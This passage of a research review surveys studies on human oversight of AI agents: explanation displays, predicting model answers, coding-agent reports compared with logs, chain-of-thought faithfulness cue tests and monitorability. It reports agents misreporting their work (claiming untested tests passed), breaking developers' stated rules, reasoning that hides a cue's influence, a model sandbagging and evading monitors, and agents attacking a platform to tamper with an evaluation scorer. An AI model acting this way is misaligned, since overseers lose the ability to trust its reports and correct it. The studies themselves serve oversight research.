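| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.6 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 |
| Case for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 |
| Case for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47% with the answer alone, 42% with the full reasoning and 44% with a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer. These figures contradict their conclusion that full reasoning and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

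People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who did not, but about as many wrong ones, so seeing the reasoning did not help them catch mistakes. Results were similar in the 2024 vehicle experiment when participants could see the Recommender's calculations.

The case for and against was the most promising display, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. People who saw the full reasoning were just as accurate overall, at 60%, but made different mistakes. Palod and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the case for and against the only display that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An operator who would lose a vehicle by accepting a bad route would prefer the display with which people accepted fewer wrong answers, even if they also refused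 a few more right ones.

The evidence for that advantage is still weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Arguments against an answer may also mislead people when the answer is right. In one example from the paper, R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the case against its answer listed possible errors that R1 had not made. Among participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem, those who saw the cases for and against an answer judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 80% for those who saw only the answer. These groups were small, but some people may have abandoned a sound judgement because of errors that weren't there.

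### Predicting the next answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people to predict what a model would do, which none of the experiments above did. They used a test called counterfactual simulatability, in which a person sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses how the model will answer a related question. If people guess better after reading the model's explanation, they have learned something from it about how the model behaves.

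One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The model answered no and explained that Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight, and that the game would damage the statuettes. The follow-up was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone changed them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader might expect the model to answer yes to the follow-up because of the first reason, or no because of the second.

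Hong and Roth asked 28 students, most of whom used language models often, to guess GPT-4's answers, even if they thought those answers were wrong. The students guessed first without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The increase, about 14 more correct guesses in 700, is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The gain was largest, from 76% to 82%, when the follow-up question included an extra fact relevant to the answer. When the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people already did well without an explanation (82%) and had little room to improve.

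Participants did worst on "what if" questions that changed the situation, answering 36% correctly before they saw the explanation and 40% after. Both scores are worse than random guessing, so people were repeatedly making the same kind of wrong prediction, as players did when they expected the tank in the strategy game to attack the weakest enemy.

Participants also wrote down how they made their guesses. Hong and Roth picked out examples and found that explanations helped when they stated a rule the model would apply again. In one example, the model explained that a US programme provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant concluded from this that few US students are guaranteed lunch at school, and based the prediction on that.

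Other explanations did not cover the condition that had changed. One was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", which left a participant unsure how the model would answer under different conditions. Some explanations were misleading. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would classify police work as dangerous, which it did not.

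This suggests that an agent should tell its operator the rule behind an action as well as the reason for it. If an aircraft reports that it returns whenever its fuel falls below 20%, the operator can predict its next return, whereas a report that it is returning for fuel explains only the current one. Hong and Roth chose their examples to illustrate patterns in the results, so the examples support this idea but do not test it. The follow-ups were also yes-or-no questions about facts, which are much simpler than the choices an agent makes during a mission.

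The paper reports much larger gains in accuracy, averaging 15 to 32 percentage points, when language models replaced human readers. These gains are weak evidence about people, because the models' guesses matched the human ones only about 60% of the time. The models could also decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one comparison, most of the gain came from the model guessing more often. Explanations raised the share of questions on which it guessed from 57% to 91%, but raised its accuracy when it guessed only from 84% to 88%.

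### Feeling surer without judging better

The human participants had to guess every time, but they also rated their confidence. Their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 once they saw the explanations, while their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Everyone guessed without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the increase in confidence and for the small gain in accuracy.

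Explanations helped players describe the agent in the strategy game, but Hong and Roth did not test whether they also helped participants describe GPT-4. Some of the extra confidence may therefore reflect real knowledge that the follow-up questions did not measure. An operator deciding whether to step in would still be relying on predictions little better than before.

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people said R1's reasoning had helped, they accepted 87% of its answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Half of all the answers were wrong, so people who found the reasoning unhelpful were right to be suspicious, whether they had spotted a flaw or could not follow it.

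Participants found R1's own reasoning helpful 57% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the explanations. They found the one-sided case for R1's answer helpful most often, at 83%. The model that wrote that case was given only the question and R1's answer, not R1's reasoning.

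## Whether deployed agents do what they say

In those experiments, people often failed to notice what was wrong with an agent's work even when they could read its trace. Operators have a further problem if the agent's messages are false or omit something they need to know. Researchers can check for this in coding agents by comparing the agent's plans and reports with a log of every file it opens and every command it runs. The software that runs the agent writes this log, not the agent itself.

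### What final reports leave out

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

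The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to identify the kinds of action the agent had taken. Its answers scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log. By this measure, someone reading only the report could identify roughly a fifth of what the agent did.

Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even if all four claims are true, they can cover no more than 7% of the 59 actions. A reader who correctly recovered those four actions and no others would score 0.13.

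Few developers would want to read a report listing 59 actions, so a summary has to leave some out. It should include anything that would change the developer's next decision, but the study can't show whether it does, because it gives every action equal weight. About 0.3% of the actions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A report that left out one of these could score better than one that left out fifty file searches.

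A report can also mislead by omission. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. If a drone reports that it searched a road and found no vehicles, but omits that smoke hid the last two kilometres, its operator may send a convoy down that road.

Developers could not use a report's completeness as a warning sign either. The share of actions left out of reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

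### When an agent departs from its plan

Many agents state a plan before they act. To measure how far agents departed from their plans, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps and logged actions into six types, including reading, writing and executing (running a command or test).

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that appear in the log in the planned order / all planned steps)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write a change and execute the tests, but its log shows read, read, execute. Two of the three planned steps appear in order and the write is missing, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

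The average divergence was 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after it departed from its plan, so departing was not a sign of bad work. An agent that finds the fault in an unexpected file should change its plan. But an operator who uses the plan to predict the agent's steps will get some of them wrong.

The true amount of divergence is uncertain. The measure could miss real departures from a plan because it ignores which file the agent reads or edits, and because a log of 59 actions may contain a short plan's sequence by chance. It could also count false departures, because a language model extracted the plans, and in a hand check about a fifth of the steps it listed were not in the agent's text.

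When an agent changes course, its report should describe what it did instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by comparing each report with both the plan and the log:

drift towards the plan = share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

In the example, suppose the agent reports that it wrote the change and ran the tests. Both steps are in the plan, but only the test run is in the log, so the score is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

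Reports did not generally favour the plan. The median score was zero, and 39% of reports scored above zero. But scores tended to be higher the further execution departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log more closely when agents kept to their plans, and to resemble the original plan when agents departed furthest from it.

If this is right, reports are least reliable when operators most need to know what has changed. But part of the pattern could come from the method. The researchers sorted plans and reports by their wording, but sorted logged actions by the tool and command the agent used. If they misclassified a phrase such as "check the tests" in both the plan and the report, they would record the actions as departing from the plan and the report as drifting back towards it, when neither had happened. They controlled for the lengths of the three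 records, but this would not remove such an error.

### False claims and who notices them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports were false. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple rules could not match to the log, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model classed 67% of the claims as supported by the log, while the hand check classed only 36% as supported. The two agreed on 56% of claims, little better than chance, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's figures. The 36% figure does not apply to reports in general either, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not settle.

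In one case, an agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another agent reported that it had sent its changes to the project's shared copy, but the log contained no such command. The researchers suggest that an interface could flag any claimed outcome that no action in the log had checked. Such a flag would have exposed the claim about the tests even if nobody had doubted the report.

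Developers notice some false claims themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions for cases where a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. A language model found 16,118 cases, and reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. A case could involve more than one problem.

| What the agent did | Share of cases |
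|---|---|
| Broke a rule or limit the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misunderstood what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a command or tool incorrectly | 3% |

When agents reported inaccurately, they typically claimed success too early. For example, an agent might report that a feature worked, and the developer would reply that it still failed. The 23% is a share of the cases developers objected to, not of all reports, and it leaves out false claims that nobody noticed. The two studies are also not independent, because about 28% of Tang's sessions come from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used.

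Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of cases. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 6%, the developer took over; and in 3%, the agent corrected itself. The study included only cases where a developer objected, so it left out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone noticed. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show that agents rarely catch their own mistakes.

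In about 90% of the cases, developers lost only effort or trust, while 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. Developers were stepping in before problems could spread, so Tang and colleagues do not take these figures as proof that the agents were safe. They doubt that developers can keep stepping in as agents work for longer in the background.

From February 2025 to April 2026, developers had fewer of these problems per message they sent, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems. That share may have grown only because other problems declined faster. The increase was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed code-editor and command-line agents separately.

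### How developers check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent work and preferred to look at the result, perhaps because they usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

Several developers trusted the plan to show what the agent had done, so if the plan looked sound, they assumed the work was too. The session logs suggest that this is risky, since agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. If agents' reports also tend to describe the abandoned plan rather than the actual work, a developer who compares the report with the plan may find that they agree and miss the departure.

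Others relied on tests. A test result is better evidence than the agent's account if the test ran and covers what matters. One developer told the agent to run the tests and show the results. This check is useful only if the results come straight from the testing software, because the agent's own statement that the tests passed would itself need checking.

Developers also skimmed the agent's summaries and reasons. One developer looked for signs that it "did the right thing based on what it said", which compares the work with the agent's own account rather than with the original request. When developers were using an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although agreement is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistake.

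One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects rather than take these shortcuts, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing how the code worked. The study included too few interviews to show how common each habit is. The habits also suited small tasks, and a quick look would reveal much less about an agent that had worked unattended for hours.

### Testing whether an agent gives its real reasons

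A log can show that a drone turned east, but not whether the obstacle it reported was the reason. Faithfulness is how far an agent's stated reasoning reflects what produced its behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning, one that includes something that played no part in the decision and one that leaves out something that did.

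In the most common test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning omits the cue.

Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and was not consistently higher for larger models.

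| What the cue told the model | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 54% |
| A label attached to the question gave this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79% |

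The models acknowledged cues that suggested cheating more often than cues that applied social pressure. This is a problem for operators, who often suggest answers themselves. An operator who tells an agent which route looks best may get a plausible argument for that route, with no sign that the suggestion affected the agent's answer.

These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Young used one language model to decide whether the reasoning relied on the cue. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, and one model's rate from 68% to 99%.

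Results also differ between studies. Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the SAT model) introduced this set of cues in 2025 and reported acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Young found 75% for R1 and suggests that more explicit cues, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Young also cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cue and judge were used.

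Users who read only a model's final answer may see even less of the cue's influence than the researchers did, and could miss it completely. In a keyword search, Young found words related to the cue in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. The first figure is higher than 70% because the search counted any mention, whether or not the reasoning relied on the cue. One model mentioned the cue in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A short answer naturally contains less than the reasoning behind it.

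A model can pass this test and still give misleading reasons, since the test covers only the cue that researchers inserted. Another method alters the reasoning itself. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who made a model answer early or removed steps from its reasoning to see whether its answer depended on the missing text. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the answer's dependence on the reasoning as a separate requirement from completeness, which means the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer.

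*Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that, as in the bank-loan example, changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

### GPT-6 Astra and harder-to-monitor reasoning

AI companies also search models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can leave out many influences on an answer and still show a plan to cheat.

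In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical document released with the model, which calls the change a "substantial decrease". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

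OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if the flagging system relied partly on the models' reasoning, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour.

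Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers of a model repeatedly. Some safety experts were more worried about later models, fearing that other companies would take the technique further and build models whose reasoning people could not read at all. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

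### Reasoning text as evidence

Imperfect reasoning text can still help people understand an agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used the agents' reasoning text to judge why. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the most common reason was to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

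The agents' actions alone could have fit several motives, just as a drone's path may fit several destinations. The motive they stated was also incriminating, which makes it more credible than an innocent one would have been. But OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' raw reasoning rather than a summary, an advantage most users don't have.

A reason that appears in an agent's written reasoning is usually stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent used a leaked answer. Suppose also that the agent mentions the leak 70% of the time when it has used it, and never otherwise. If the reasoning mentions the leak, the investigator can be certain that the agent used it. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 23%, or to about 38% for an agent that mentions the leak 40% of the time.

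Reasoning text may be most informative on difficult tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in June that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. It concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, although monitoring systems varied in quality and people or agents could disable or fool them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task well. It also cites evidence that a model may keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

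Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, found signs that the written reasoning of one fairly small model was informative but incomplete. The model played 250 repeated games, deciding each round whether to cooperate with an opponent. It generally settled on a view of the opponent's strategy before choosing a move, and its choice stayed open until almost the end of the reasoning. The reasoning also influenced what the model predicted later, since removing a sentence could change those predictions. But the model's internal activity contained ideas that its reasoning sometimes left out, including the fear that its opponent would exploit it.
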